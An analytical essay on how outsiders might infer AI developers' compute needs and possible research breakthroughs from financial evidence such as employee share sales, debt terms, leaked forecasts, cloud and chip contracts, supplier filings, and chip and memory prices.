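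Staff share sales raise the same issue on a smaller scale. Private companies sometimes let employees sell shares to outside investors at a set price. The company receives none of this money, so a shortage of compute cannot explain a sale. Employees who know of a breakthrough should want to keep their shares, so unusually few sellers might suggest one. But people with most of their wealth in one company have reason to sell some of it whatever they believe, and many employees would not know about a secret result. If 500 out of 5,000 employees knew and all of them kept their shares, sales would fall by only about a tenth, assuming everyone owned a similar amount.

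### Amazon's $35 billion condition

The conditional part of Amazon's investment in OpenAI is unusual because it may depend directly on research. According to GeekWire's account of the filings, Amazon must buy the remaining shares if OpenAI holds a public offering or if a "Mandatory Funding Event" occurs. Amazon redacted the definition of that event, after which it has five business days to pay.

While the companies were still negotiating, Muppidi, Gardizy and Holmes reported in *Amazon's $50 Billion Investment in OpenAI Could Hinge on IPO, AGI* that the money could depend on artificial general intelligence (AGI), loosely meaning AI that matches human abilities. Altman later told CNBC, "We're not doing new deals that stop when AGI gets reached." GeekWire took this as a sign that the undisclosed milestone is something else. But Altman was describing deals that end at AGI, so his remark doesn't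 rule out a payment that falls due when OpenAI reaches it.

If Amazon paid the $35 billion before OpenAI had published a prospectus, outsiders could infer that either OpenAI had reached the milestone or Amazon had used its right to buy early. That would be a much more specific clue than another large round. But it may never appear, because OpenAI plans to go public in 2027, which would trigger the payment even without the milestone, and Amazon's obligation expires at the end of 2028.

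### Lenders and the risk of failure

In a study published in August 2026, Epoch AI traced nearly $50 billion of borrowing behind Anthropic's expansion. Anthropic had announced the expansion in November 2025, when its annualized revenue was below $9 billion, and its partners arranged much of the debt before its sales surged.

About $34.5 billion of the debt pays for more than a gigawatt of Google's AI chips (TPUs). A special-purpose company borrows the money, buys the chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years. The lease payments repay the lenders, who can claim the chips if Anthropic stops paying. Separate project companies borrowed about $15.2 billion to build five data centres, which Fluidstack will rent and supply to its partner Anthropic.

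Broadcom's backstop covers $30 billion of the chip debt. Of this, $6 billion pays one percentage point more than US government bonds and $24 billion pays 5.75%. The remaining $4.5 billion has no backstop and pays 8.5%. Lenders of the $4.5 billion are also repaid after the others, so Epoch AI treats the 2.75-point gap between the 5.75% and 8.5% rates as an upper limit on the backstop's value to lenders.

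Even the 8.5% rate says little about Anthropic's research. Suppose a company owes its lenders $110 and has three possible futures:

| Outcome | Company is worth | Lenders get | Shareholders get | Chance before good news | Chance after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure | $50 | $50 | $0 | 5% | 5% |
| Ordinary success | $300 | $110 | $190 | 90% | 75% |
| Breakthrough | $3,000 | $110 | $2,890 | 5% | 20% |

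The good news raises the average payment to shareholders from about $316 to $721. Lenders can expect $107 before and after the news, because they get $110 whether the company does well or spectacularly. A breakthrough would matter to them only if it made failure less likely. Once they are satisfied that the company will survive, they have little reason to investigate how good the research is.

Broadcom's promise weakens the connection further, since the lenders it protects can claim most of their money from Broadcom. At the Lake Mariner data centre, the debt pays 7.75% interest despite Google's support. Epoch AI suggests lenders there were worried about construction delays and the limits of Google's promise.

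Outsiders can also infer little from the decision to borrow. Under the Myers–Majluf argument, a developer with good news should prefer debt to shares, but Anthropic raised $65 billion from shareholders in the same half-year. Chips and buildings also suit borrowing, because lenders can take them over if the borrower defaults. Outsiders can learn the delivery schedule from the debt, because lenders will release the chip money in about 16 stages as the equipment arrives, with around $24 billion paid out by summer 2027.

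Epoch AI concludes that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit on compute growth. If so, a developer with a secret breakthrough could expand for some time on borrowed money, without selling undervalued shares or explaining itself to new shareholders.

### Leaked forecasts

Forecasts for investors seem to be the most direct evidence of what a developer expects, since the company writes them. Most leaked forecasts are OpenAI's, and they have changed a great deal. An older set projected total losses of $44 billion from 2023 to 2028 and a profit of $14 billion in 2029, according to PC Gamer's *OpenAI's internal documents predict $14 billion loss in 2026 according to report*. By November 2025, OpenAI expected to burn $115 billion of cash through 2029 and reach about $200 billion of annual revenue by 2030, according to Fortune (2025).

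Muppidi and Palazzolo report in *OpenAI Boosts Revenue Forecasts, Predicts $111 Billion More Cash Burn Through 2030* that OpenAI then raised its revenue outlook for the next five years by about 27% and more than doubled its expected cash burn through 2030. The oldest set of figures is not strictly comparable with the others, because losses and cash burn are different measures, but the expected cost of reaching profitability has clearly grown.

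Short-range forecasts have also been wrong. OpenAI's 2025 revenue was $13.07 billion, almost a third above its internal target of $10 billion, according to Feedbagel's *OpenAI's 2025 Financial Leak Shows $34B in Spending Against $13B Revenue*. Its adjusted gross margin was 33%, below its target of 46%, The Decoder reports.

Anthropic spent a smaller share of its revenue on compute than it had forecast. Rolfes reports that the company spent 71 cents on compute per dollar of revenue in the first quarter of 2026 and projected 56 cents for the second. The half-year totals in its prospectus imply about 48 cents, if both sources define compute in the same way.

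If a company can miss its revenue forecast for the next year by 31%, its forecast for 2030 is a poor guide to subtle research progress. In *OpenAI, Forecasts and Guesses*, Peers doubts that anyone can take OpenAI's projection of $284 billion for that year seriously, and suggests that the company stop issuing long-range forecasts. The investor Jim Chanos has said such forecasts may be "just guesses".

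A company raising money has an incentive to be optimistic about revenue, so an admission that costs will be higher is more believable than a promise of higher sales. Admitting to higher costs isn't entirely against the company's interest, though, since a huge research budget can also impress investors. When a document is leaked, whoever leaks it chooses which pages the public sees.

The most useful detail in OpenAI's forecasts may be how it divides its compute spending. It expected to spend $665 billion on training and running models through 2030, with nearly $440 billion, or about two thirds, going to training. The training figure is closer to a research budget than any valuation or interest rate is. But a developer whose human researchers were training ever larger models could make the same forecast. A sharp rise in the share of research spending that goes to capital rather than labor would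 be stronger evidence that AI is automating research.

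## What do cloud and chip contracts reveal?

OpenAI has revised its forecasts several times with few consequences. A signed compute contract is harder to back out of, because it can oblige a developer to pay for years even if its expectations turn out to be wrong. But the headline total may be a minimum or a maximum, and one party may be free to end the contract within months.

### The terms of a compute contract

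Most contracts have seven terms worth checking, and each has at least one explanation unrelated to the buyer's expectations.

| Term | What it could show about the buyer | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Total value | How much compute it may want | The figure may be a ceiling, or cover 20 years |
| Start date | When it expects to need the compute | The supplier may have nothing available sooner |
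| Length | How long it expects the need to last | Lenders may insist on a long contract before they finance a building |
| Chip type | What work it plans to run | The buyer may take whatever chips it can get |
| Firm or optional volume | What it is sure it can pay for, and what it might want beyond that | The supplier may refuse to offer options |
| Prepayment | That it values the compute enough to give up cash early | The supplier may doubt that it will pay later |
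| Right to cancel | That it is unsure of its needs | The supplier may have asked for the right |

Firm and optional volumes can reveal different parts of a buyer's forecast. Amodei said in December 2025 that Anthropic plans around a low-growth scenario, near the 10th percentile, so that it can still pay its bills if demand disappoints, EconoTimes reports. A buyer that follows this rule commits only to what it can afford in a bad year and seeks options on the rest. If research results made the best outcomes more likely, it would want more options before it wanted more firm volume. Outsiders may learn little about those options, because a company's table of obligations leaves out compute it has no duty to buy.

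The type of chip ordered is less informative for Anthropic than for most buyers. Anthropic runs its models on chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, and Forlini describes software that the company built over several years to assign work among them. An order for one kind of chip therefore doesn't show whether Anthropic will use the chips to serve customers or run experiments.

An exit clause doesn't necessarily show that an AI developer doubts its own forecasts, because the other party may have asked for it. Anthropic's contracts with SpaceX have a 90-day exit clause, but SpaceX's chief executive, Elon Musk, wrote in May 2026 that "the short term was our request, not Anthropic's", according to *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026).

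### Paying extra for compute now

A large order for 2029 can be cheap to place. Suppose a unit of compute will cost 1 in that year and bring in 3 if the developer needs it, and that cancelling beforehand costs 0.1. With *p* as the probability of needing it, the order is worth placing when

*p* × 2 > (1 − *p*) × 0.1, which means *p* > 1/21.

A developer would sign even if it saw only a 5% chance of needing the compute. If it couldn't cancel and had to pay the full price, it would sign only if that chance were at least 1/3.

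By contrast, when compute is for immediate use, costs 2 and is billed from this month, buying it makes sense only if the developer already has work for it worth more than 2. The price therefore sets a lower limit on what the compute is worth to the buyer today. A developer whose plans had worked out would have bought the same capacity earlier for less, so paying a premium suggests that its needs jumped unexpectedly or that its regular supplies came late.

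Anthropic paid such a premium in the third quarter of 2026, when it spent $5.0 billion on short-term compute, about half of its compute bill. Compute costs rose from 48 to 58 cents per dollar of revenue. Anthropic also went from an operating profit of $974 million to a loss of $567 million (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*), though it would still have made a profit without a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for matching donations.

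Customer demand could explain the whole premium. Parekh estimates that Anthropic would gain $1.3 billion by switching on its data centres a month early, and quotes The Information as saying that each server Anthropic plugs in sooner "could be wildly profitable". The technology analyst Nick Patience cites a November survey by the research firm Futurum in which 62% of companies using Claude said that usage limits had slowed or blocked their work in the previous 30 days, compared with 37% for ChatGPT. Anthropic was evidently still short of compute after a quarter of expensive buying.

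The survey can't show how Anthropic used the new compute, because customers would also have hit limits if Anthropic had given more capacity to its own researchers. In the filing that disclosed the $5.0 billion, Anthropic also said that it might "imminently" meet its own definition of research progress dramatically accelerated by AI. So the premium is good evidence that Anthropic suddenly needed more compute, but it reveals little about why. It would be stronger evidence of research use if a developer paid it while its customers already had all the capacity they wanted.

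### Adding up Anthropic's commitments

When Anthropic published its prospectus on October 26, Forlini reported four large sums in Fortune:

- $417 billion of deals that start in 2026 and 2027
- $125 billion to $150 billion of further capacity that starts between 2028 and 2031
- up to $120.5 billion with SpaceX through 2029
- $125.2 billion of lease payments, before interest, for dedicated sites that partners will run for Anthropic

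The sums add up to between $788 billion and $813 billion, close to the widely cited figure of about $800 billion. But the match seems to be a coincidence, because the sums probably overlap and one is only an estimate.

Forlini dates the $417 billion of deals to December 31, 2025, which cannot be right. On that day Anthropic had $54.6 billion of purchase commitments and $50.2 billion of leases that had not yet started, according to Global Data Center Hub. Together these come to about $105 billion at most, assuming no overlap. Sean dates the largest cloud contracts to 2026, with Google's in March and Amazon's in April. Anthropic's last audited accounts end on December 31, 2025, and companies list important later deals in a note to such accounts, so Fortune probably mistook these later deals for ones signed on that date.

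If the $417 billion covers deals from 2026, it very likely includes SpaceX, whose agreements date from May to October of that year. Counting SpaceX only once lowers Forlini's figures to between $667 billion and $692 billion. Kahn, also writing in Fortune on October 26, put cloud contracts, including SpaceX's, at $475 billion or more and the total at up to $750 billion. The difference between those two figures matches the $125.2 billion of leases plus the full $150 billion for 2028 to 2031.

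That last $150 billion is an estimate of what Anthropic may spend on Google's chips. It was not yet a commitment, and the company left it out of its table of obligations. A few days earlier, Parekh had gone through a leaked draft of the prospectus and described up to $150 billion as still "in negotiation". Without the $150 billion, Kahn's total falls to about $600 billion.

Anthropic had left its own total blank in October. On November 2 it reported $895.4 billion of purchase commitments and leases, which it amended to $900.9 billion on November 10. The company's total is more reliable than the press totals because the company could remove overlaps that outsiders could only guess at. It is also higher, probably because it counts more of the leases for buildings and power, some of which last 20 years. New deals also added to it. Google's minimum alone rose from $114.5 billion to $121.3 billion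 in the week between the two filings.

The largest disclosed cloud contracts differ a good deal in how firmly they bind Anthropic.

| Supplier | Amount | Period | How the contract could end or shrink |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | Anthropic pays the difference if it spends less |
| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion | May 2026 into 2029 | Either side can give 90 days' notice from early 2027 |
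| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | Anthropic can leave only over a serious breach that Amazon fails to fix |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to June 2033 | Anthropic can cancel capacity that Microsoft has not delivered |
| Nscale | Up to $44.6 billion | Six years | The deal depends on Nscale finding finance |
| Lambda | $34.9 billion | Not given | Anthropic may cancel, because Lambda missed a deadline for its site lease |

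Zinner (2026), in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*, notes that it had been unclear whether AI companies' announced commitments were minimum payments or limits on what they could buy. Anthropic's commitments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft are minimums, while those to SpaceX and Nscale are limits, so the sum of all five is neither the least nor the most Anthropic will pay.

Cape Fear Advisors reports that about $213.8 billion of the $895.4 billion is either conditional or already cancellable by Anthropic or its supplier. Anthropic expects to pay only $4.3 billion of this by September 2027. The SpaceX contracts must be mostly outside this category, since two months at their full rate of $3.1 billion a month would exceed $4.3 billion. If either side gave notice as early as possible, the SpaceX contracts would end in April and May 2027. Even at the full rate from October until then,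 Anthropic would owe about $25 billion, or a fifth of the contracts' headline figure.

Anthropic might well cancel short-term compute contracts without having lowered its expectations. It has said it intends to replace short-term compute with cheaper long-term capacity as its dedicated sites open, and Cape Fear Advisors expects it to drop the SpaceX contracts first. A cancellation in 2027 could therefore reflect new capacity rather than falling demand.

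The contracts for later years don't show explosive growth in Anthropic's need for compute. Parekh puts its capacity at 1.4 gigawatts in 2025, 5 in 2026, 9.5 in 2027 and over 15 in 2028. Capacity more than triples in 2026, roughly doubles in 2027 and grows by about 60% in 2028. A company that expected automated research to multiply its need for compute might have been expected to order at a rising growth rate. However, Anthropic arranges most of its compute 12 to 18 months ahead, so in late 2026 it had not finished buying for 2028, and its plans for that year were a lower limit.

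Outsiders who relied on Anthropic's announcements would have missed nearly two thirds of its planned spending. On September 6, *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026) counted just over $180 billion in commitments in those announcements. Later that month, Reuters saw a confidential draft of the prospectus that put planned spending with six partners at $518 billion or more over a decade, as reported in KSL's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*. Anthropic signed some deals in between, but not nearly enough to explain the gap.

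### How a supplier's filings can expose its customer

On May 6, Anthropic announced that it would use all the compute at SpaceX's Colossus 1 data centre, but did not say what it would pay or for how long. SpaceX's prospectus later showed that Anthropic had agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month, and put the capacity at about 325,000 Nvidia chips across two sites. That works out at roughly $5.30 per chip per hour. An outsider can compare this price with other rental prices to judge how badly Anthropic wanted the capacity.

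The regulator's staff asked SpaceX why it had not filed the contracts themselves. SpaceX's lawyers replied that its business did not substantially depend on Anthropic, because the company could easily find other uses for the capacity and either party could end the contracts on 90 days' notice. A short exit clause can therefore help keep a contract's text out of the public record.

SpaceX stopped naming Anthropic after it went public. US companies must disclose when one customer provides 10% or more of their revenue, but they can withhold the name. SpaceX's reports mention a "Customer B", which accounted for 19.5% of revenue in the second quarter of 2026 and 34.5%, or about $5.03 billion, in the third. At the rate in the prospectus, Anthropic would have paid $3.75 billion for that quarter. Anyone who guessed that Customer B was Anthropic could have worked out on October 22 that the deal had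 grown by about a third.

Four days later, Anthropic's prospectus showed that the SpaceX deal had grown much more. The monthly payment would reach about $3.1 billion in December, two and a half times the rate SpaceX had disclosed in June. The deal's maximum value had risen from about $45 billion under the June terms to $84.5 billion in the September draft, as relayed by 凤凰网's *Anthropic与SpaceX签署最高845亿美元算力协议，可提前90天发通知解除* (2026), and then to $120.5 billion. Anthropic was adding capacity for delivery within months, which fits the sudden need described above better than any of its orders for 2028.

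Bloomberg reported on October 29 that Customer B was Anthropic. Customer B's $5.03 billion also nearly equals the $5.0 billion that Anthropic spent on short-term compute in the same quarter. The two figures seem likely to be the same money, though neither company has said so and Cape Fear Advisors stops short of saying it. If so, SpaceX supplied nearly all of the compute for which Anthropic paid a premium.

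Smaller suppliers can also reveal information about a developer, because many of them need public investors. Nscale, a London company, agreed in August 2026 to rent capacity in West Virginia to Anthropic for $45 billion over six years (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic signs $45B compute deal with Britain's Nscale*). Within a month, it filed to go public (Deutscher, 2026, *Data center builder Nscale files for IPO after multibillion-dollar Anthropic deal*). A company selling shares on the strength of one big contract has good reason to publicize it, and investors will want to know how firm it is. In this case, Anthropic itself disclosed in an amended filing that Nscale had promised only its "best efforts" to find the finance.

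Larger suppliers disclose their remaining performance obligations, or contracted revenue not yet earned, every quarter. This figure excludes much of the optional volume because, under US accounting rules, a contract that the customer can cancel without a substantial penalty generally counts only up to the date the customer could leave. Google's total should therefore include almost all of its $121.3 billion minimum, while SpaceX's should include only a small part of its $120.5 billion.

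A jump in a cloud provider's remaining performance obligations can reveal a large customer that publishes nothing itself. Oracle's rose from $138 billion to $455 billion in a single quarter in 2025. Almost no private buyer could have signed for that much, and the Wall Street Journal soon reported that OpenAI had agreed to buy about $300 billion of compute over roughly five years, starting in 2027. Microsoft disclosed OpenAI's share directly, saying in January 2026 that OpenAI accounted for about 45% of its $625 billion total, which is roughly $281 billion.

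The same method works badly when a supplier has several customers of this size. Amazon's cloud business had about $578 billion under contract at the end of September 2026, and Sean calculates that Anthropic's minimum equals about 19% of it. Outsiders could estimate that share, and OpenAI's, only because the companies had announced the rough size of their deals. Cape Fear Advisors notes that Amazon's latest quarterly report also describes a credit facility for Anthropic that becomes available as Amazon meets targets for delivering compute. Any borrowing under it would show that some of the capacity had arrived.

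### OpenAI's gigawatts and OpenAI's orders

OpenAI had published no prospectus by early December 2026, so most of what outsiders know about its contracts comes from announcements and its suppliers. It announced the size of several deals in gigawatts of power that the chips will draw, and outsiders can't tell from that figure whether anyone has to pay.

| Supplier | What the companies announced | How binding it was by spring 2026 |
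|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | $250 billion of additional cloud services (October 2025) | Contract, included in Microsoft's reported obligations |
| Oracle | 4.5 gigawatts, reportedly worth $300 billion | Contract, with most payments due from 2027 |
| Amazon | $38 billion over seven years (November 2025), plus $100 billion over eight (February 2026) | Contract |
| AMD | 6 gigawatts of chips (October 2025) | Supply agreement in stages, with the first gigawatt due in late 2026 |
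| Nvidia | At least 10 gigawatts, with up to $100 billion of investment from Nvidia (September 2025) | Letter of intent; Nvidia put $30 billion into OpenAI's 2026 funding round |
| Broadcom | 10 gigawatts of chips designed by OpenAI (October 2025) | Outline terms for delivery between 2026 and 2029 |

The four deals measured in gigawatts total 30.5, which matches the "more than 30" that The Decoder counted for 2025. Nvidia and Broadcom account for 20 gigawatts, about two thirds of the total, and neither had a full purchase contract when it announced its deal. Nvidia warned investors in November 2025 that it might never sign a definitive agreement with OpenAI. The same gigawatt of working capacity could also appear in two announcements, because Oracle supplies buildings with chips in them, while AMD, Nvidia and Broadcom supply chips that need a building.

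The cloud contracts are firmer than the chip partnerships. OpenAI's contracts with Microsoft ($250 billion), Oracle ($300 billion) and Amazon ($138 billion) add up to $688 billion, most of the $750 billion in total commitments it reportedly had in September 2026. The companies may have amended these contracts, and the totals may not cover the same years. Still, the small gap suggests that the chip partnerships had added fairly little in binding orders a year after OpenAI announced them.

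AMD's deal with OpenAI is harder to interpret than an ordinary purchase. It gave OpenAI the right to acquire up to 160 million AMD shares for almost nothing, in stages, as OpenAI deploys the chips and AMD's share price reaches set targets. OpenAI would therefore have had a reason to announce a large order even if it only slightly preferred more compute. The premium Anthropic paid for short-term capacity is better evidence of need, because Anthropic received only compute in return.

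The loose terms also help explain how OpenAI could lower its spending target from $1.4 trillion to about $600 billion within months. The two targets may not cover the same period, but a company with $1.4 trillion of firm contracts could not have cut them so easily. Much of the larger figure was probably capacity that OpenAI hoped to use but had never promised to buy.

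## What do suppliers' results and big technology companies' capital spending reveal?

Nvidia and Broadcom record revenue from a developer's announced gigawatts only when they ship the chips, so their results leave out capacity that the developer merely hoped to use. Nvidia's revenue for the quarter to October 25, 2026 was $115.8 billion, 103% higher than a year earlier. But outsiders can trace little of that money to any one developer, and the leading AI developers use less of the world's compute than their prominence suggests.

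### How much of the world's compute do developers use?

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates how much compute five developers had at the end of 2025. It measures compute in H100 equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would provide the same computing power.

OpenAI's computing capacity is the easiest to estimate because the company disclosed the power capacity of its data centres, which was 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI assumed a mix of Nvidia chips and used the power draw of each type to estimate a total of 1.7 million H100 equivalents. It checked this by dividing OpenAI's reported cloud bill of $16 billion by plausible rental prices, and got a broadly similar answer.

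The world total is less certain because it depends on how long new chips take to install. Chip companies had sold about 20 million H100 equivalents by the end of 2025. About 16 million of those were running by then if installation takes one quarter, or 12 million if it takes two. The shares below assume 16 million.

| Developer | H100 equivalents | Share of world total | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
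| OpenAI | 1.7 million | 11% | Power capacity that OpenAI disclosed |
| Anthropic | 1 million or more | 6% or more | An OpenAI memo and the size of Amazon's Indiana site |
| xAI | 0.6 to 0.7 million | 4% | Its data centres in Memphis |
| Google DeepMind | Under 2 million | Under 13% | A guess that it uses slightly under half of Google's chips |
| Meta's AI lab | About 1 million | About 6% | A guess that it uses about half of Meta's chips |

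Epoch AI describes these estimates as more tentative than its usual work. If OpenAI's power figure covers whole buildings rather than just computing equipment, its total could be up to 30% lower. On the other hand, if only 12 million chips were running, OpenAI's share would be 14%. Under either assumption, the five developers together probably had less than half of the world's AI compute. Likely users of the rest include smaller developers, recommendation systems, and models for images or biology.

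The leading developers' share of the world's compute is probably growing. OpenAI's compute roughly quadrupled in 2025, while the world's tripled. If OpenAI and Anthropic together started with 20% and kept outgrowing the world at that rate, they would have 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five. Suppliers' totals would then be much more informative about the two companies, but still wouldn't show which of them was buying.

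### A 2.5% increase in a total that grows 19% a quarter

If a developer that accounts for 5% of a supplier's sales suddenly raises its orders by half, the supplier's total sales rise by 2.5% (0.05 × 0.5). A supplier that doubles its revenue every year already grows by about 19% a quarter, so the extra orders would raise the growth an outsider sees to about 21%. Nvidia's quarterly growth varied between 18% and 22% over the five quarters to October 2026, so a quarter at 21% would not have stood out.

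The extra orders in the example would have come to about $2.4 billion, and professional analysts make larger errors than that. Wheatley (2026) reports in *Business as usual for Nvidia as it beats expectations* that analysts had expected revenue of $109.1 billion for the October quarter, $6.7 billion too low.

Even the length of a quarter can affect a supplier's revenue more than one developer's orders do. Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026) reports that Nvidia expects revenue of about $130 billion in the following quarter, a rise of 12%. But that quarter has 14 weeks instead of the usual 13, so revenue per week would rise by only about 4%. The extra week adds three times as much revenue as the developer's additional orders.

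A bigger buyer would be easier to notice. OpenAI added about 1.3 million H100 equivalents in 2025, roughly a tenth of what the industry sold that year. Doubling that purchase would have increased the industry's sales by around 10%, if suppliers had enough chips to sell.

### When every chip is already sold

For much of 2026, the supply of Nvidia's chips did not keep up with demand. In August, its finance chief, Colette Kress, forecast revenue growth of about 70% for the fiscal year ending in January 2028 and called it "a supply-constrained outlook", according to Statementdog's transcript, *輝達 (NVDA) 2027 Q2 法說會逐字稿*. *Nvidia gave its first-ever year-ahead forecast* (Gerut, 2026) reports that the company put growth in demand at 100%. If supply and demand started out equal, customers would want 2 chips for every 1 they had bought before and would get 1.7, leaving 15% of demand unmet. The 100%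 figure comes from Nvidia, which sells the chips and was also trying to calm fears of an AI bubble.

When demand exceeds supply, Nvidia's revenue measures what the factories can produce. If one developer doubled its orders, that revenue might not change, because the developer would join a queue or take chips that would have gone to someone else. Nvidia raised its growth forecast to 75% in November, probably because it had secured more supply. Kress still said on December 1 that demand exceeded supply, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia CFO Reaffirms 75% Fiscal 2028 Revenue-Growth Outlook After Huang’s Return* (2026).

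Nvidia reports sales by customer group, which can hide a single buyer's purchases. In mid-2026 it moved one unnamed company from one group to another and restated its earlier figures. The difference between the old and restated figures gives that company's purchases.

| Quarter ending | Unnamed company | All other customers | Growth, all others | Nvidia's total | Growth, total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
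| July 2025 | $0.3 billion | $46.5 billion | | $46.7 billion | |
| October 2025 | $4.8 billion | $52.2 billion | 12% | $57.0 billion | 22% |
| January 2026 | $8.4 billion | $59.7 billion | 14% | $68.1 billion | 20% |
| April 2026 | $5.2 billion | $76.4 billion | 28% | $81.6 billion | 20% |

In half a year the company went from almost nothing to 12% of Nvidia's revenue, and then it cut its purchases by more than a third. Nvidia's total grew by about a fifth in every quarter regardless. Sales to everyone else accelerated just as the company cut back, as one would expect if other buyers had been waiting for the chips, though this could be a coincidence. (Nvidia said only that the company's business model had changed. SpaceX, which began renting data centres to Anthropic in May 2026, would fit that description.)

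An AI developer can also gain compute without a new sale by Nvidia. When Anthropic rented Colossus 1 from SpaceX, the chips were already installed, and they added about 300,000 H100 equivalents to the million or so Anthropic had at the end of 2025.

Nvidia's commitments to its own suppliers are a better guide to what it expects, because current factory output doesn't limit them. Nvidia (2026) disclosed commitments of $119 billion as of April 2026. By October they had more than tripled to $390 billion, while quarterly revenue rose 42%. Nvidia evidently expects much higher sales, but it was buying for several years ahead and for all its customers. It may also have ordered early because parts were scarce.

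### Prices move sooner than revenue

Extra demand that can't increase revenue can still raise prices, particularly for short-term rentals. Suppose that long contracts tie up 80% of the world's compute and the supply is fixed for a few months. Extra orders equal to 2.5% of all compute are then 12.5% of the short-term market, and other renters have to give up that much. If they cut their use by 0.5% for each 1% increase in price, the price must rise by about

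12.5% ÷ 0.5 = 25%.

The numbers are illustrative, but they show how an order too small to notice in Nvidia's revenue could move rental prices a long way.

By May 2026 the price of renting an AI chip for an hour had risen by about 30% that year, according to Epoch AI. Older chips would normally get cheaper to rent, because AI chips become about 30% more cost-effective each year. Epoch AI considers OpenAI and Anthropic the most likely causes of the increase. Even if that's right, we can't tell from the price whether they needed the chips for research or to serve customers. Anthropic's sales had roughly tripled in the first quarter, so customer demand could easily explain its part of the increase.

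Memory prices are a second measure. AI chips need large amounts of fast memory, and the Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix supply roughly 70% of the world's DRAM, the main type. The Federal Reserve staff note *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026) therefore suggests using the Bank of Korea's index of semiconductor export prices as a proxy for memory costs.

A developer that needed compute this month would push up the rental price of chips that are already running, while one that placed a large order for next year might eventually push up the price of memory for new chips. The Korean memory index is an official statistic, whereas many rental prices are private. But the index is probably the weaker clue to any one developer's behaviour, because phones and personal computers also use DRAM, and a production problem could raise its price with no change in AI demand.

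Nvidia's list prices change even more slowly. The company says its pricing generally doesn't follow short-term changes in its costs. It expects its gross margin to fall from 74.8% to between 71% and 72% in the quarter ending in January 2027, which suggests that costs are rising faster than prices. Shilov reports that Nvidia has revised its pricing strategy for the next fiscal year.

Nvidia has given some financially strong customers longer to pay during the chip shortage, under large agreements that cover several quarters, even though a supplier could be expected to demand payment in advance when chips are scarce. Customers owed Nvidia $63.1 billion in July 2026, up from $38.5 billion in January. An outsider looking for prepayments would therefore have missed the shortage. Waiting lists and decisions about whom to serve first might reveal more, but suppliers seldom publish them. Nvidia did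 announce in August that Amazon's cloud business would deploy another 2 million of its chips by mid-2028, but Amazon could rent them to Anthropic, OpenAI or thousands of ordinary companies.

### What the notes about large customers identify

Like SpaceX, Nvidia has to report any customer that reaches 10% of its revenue, but these customers often don't use the chips themselves. Its "direct customers" include distributors and companies that assemble servers, as well as cloud companies and some AI developers.

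In the first half of Nvidia's 2027 fiscal year, three direct customers accounted for 16%, 15% and 13% of its revenue. In the second quarter alone, only one reached 10%. At least two of the three must therefore have cut their purchases by roughly a quarter or more between the first quarter and the second, while Nvidia's total revenue grew 18%.

That probably happened because American cloud companies were getting more of their chips through server makers and fewer directly from Nvidia, not because demand suddenly fell. Many server makers have their headquarters in Taiwan. In the same filing, revenue from customers based in Taiwan rose from $12.0 billion to $27.0 billion between the two quarters, while revenue from customers based in the United States fell from $63.8 billion to $60.1 billion.

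Nvidia's division of its data centre sales into two groups doesn't isolate developers either. One group is "hyperscale" customers, and the other is specialized AI clouds, industry and other businesses. Chips that OpenAI rents from Microsoft would count as hyperscale if Microsoft bought them, but would fall into the second group if Microsoft rented them from a specialized AI cloud.

The filing comes closest to identifying a developer as a source of revenue where Nvidia estimates that "one AI research and deployment company" contributed a meaningful amount by renting from Nvidia's customers. OpenAI describes itself in those words, but Nvidia did not name the company or give a figure. Nvidia does name OpenAI elsewhere in the filing, because it has guaranteed up to $105 billion of lease and power payments for OpenAI's planned data centres in Ohio. That note gives their capacity as about 4.25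 gigawatts, the length of the leases as 20 years and the expected start as the fiscal year ending in January 2029. A supplier's guarantees may therefore reveal more about a developer's plans than the supplier's sales do.

Some of Nvidia's sales may also come before any developer needs the chips. Nvidia has promised to rent capacity from certain AI clouds that buy its chips, and these promises totalled $36 billion in July 2026. The clouds can rent the capacity to someone else if they find a better price. Until they do, Nvidia has recorded revenue for chips that no outside customer has asked to use.

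Broadcom has fewer large AI customers, so a single order is easier to see. In September 2025 it disclosed more than $10 billion of orders from an unnamed new customer. Many observers correctly inferred that an AI developer was making a huge purchase but guessed that it was OpenAI. In December, Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, said it was Anthropic. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures chips for Nvidia, Broadcom and AMD, is one step further from the developers. It publishes its revenue monthly, but the total also includes processors for Apple's phones.

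### Capital spending at the cloud companies

Cloud companies tell investors how much capital expenditure they plan, so their forecasts can look further ahead than a supplier's latest sales. In Nvidia's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), the company put expected capital expenditure by the top five at nearly $800 billion in 2026 and $1.3 trillion in 2027. The increase of about $500 billion is ten times what Brockman testified that OpenAI would spend on compute in 2026. (The comparison is rough, because OpenAI's figure is mostly rent for a year and the cloud companies' assets last for several.)

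Soto and colleagues explain why it is hard to tell how much of this capital spending is for AI. Amazon, usually the largest spender, also builds warehouses, and servers and networking equipment made up only about a third of its property and equipment at the end of 2025. That figure covers everything Amazon had accumulated, so the share in its recent spending is probably higher. Reported capital spending can also be too low, because cloud companies increasingly lease data centres and some of those costs never appear as capital expenditure. And if memory becomes more expensive, companies can spend more without getting any more compute.

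The US Census Bureau's figures for data centre construction come early, because buildings go up before servers are installed, but they leave out the equipment, which makes up most of a data centre's value. The government's figures for computer investment include that equipment, but also ordinary office machines. Soto and colleagues recommend following all three measures together. That may be good enough for tracking AI's effect on the whole economy, which is their aim, but none of the three identifies the developer that will use a data centre.

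A slowdown would be just as ambiguous. Soto and colleagues say it could mean companies had met the demand for infrastructure, expected lower returns or had trouble raising money. A cloud company might also slow down because it had run out of sites with enough electricity, even while its customers were asking for more computing capacity.

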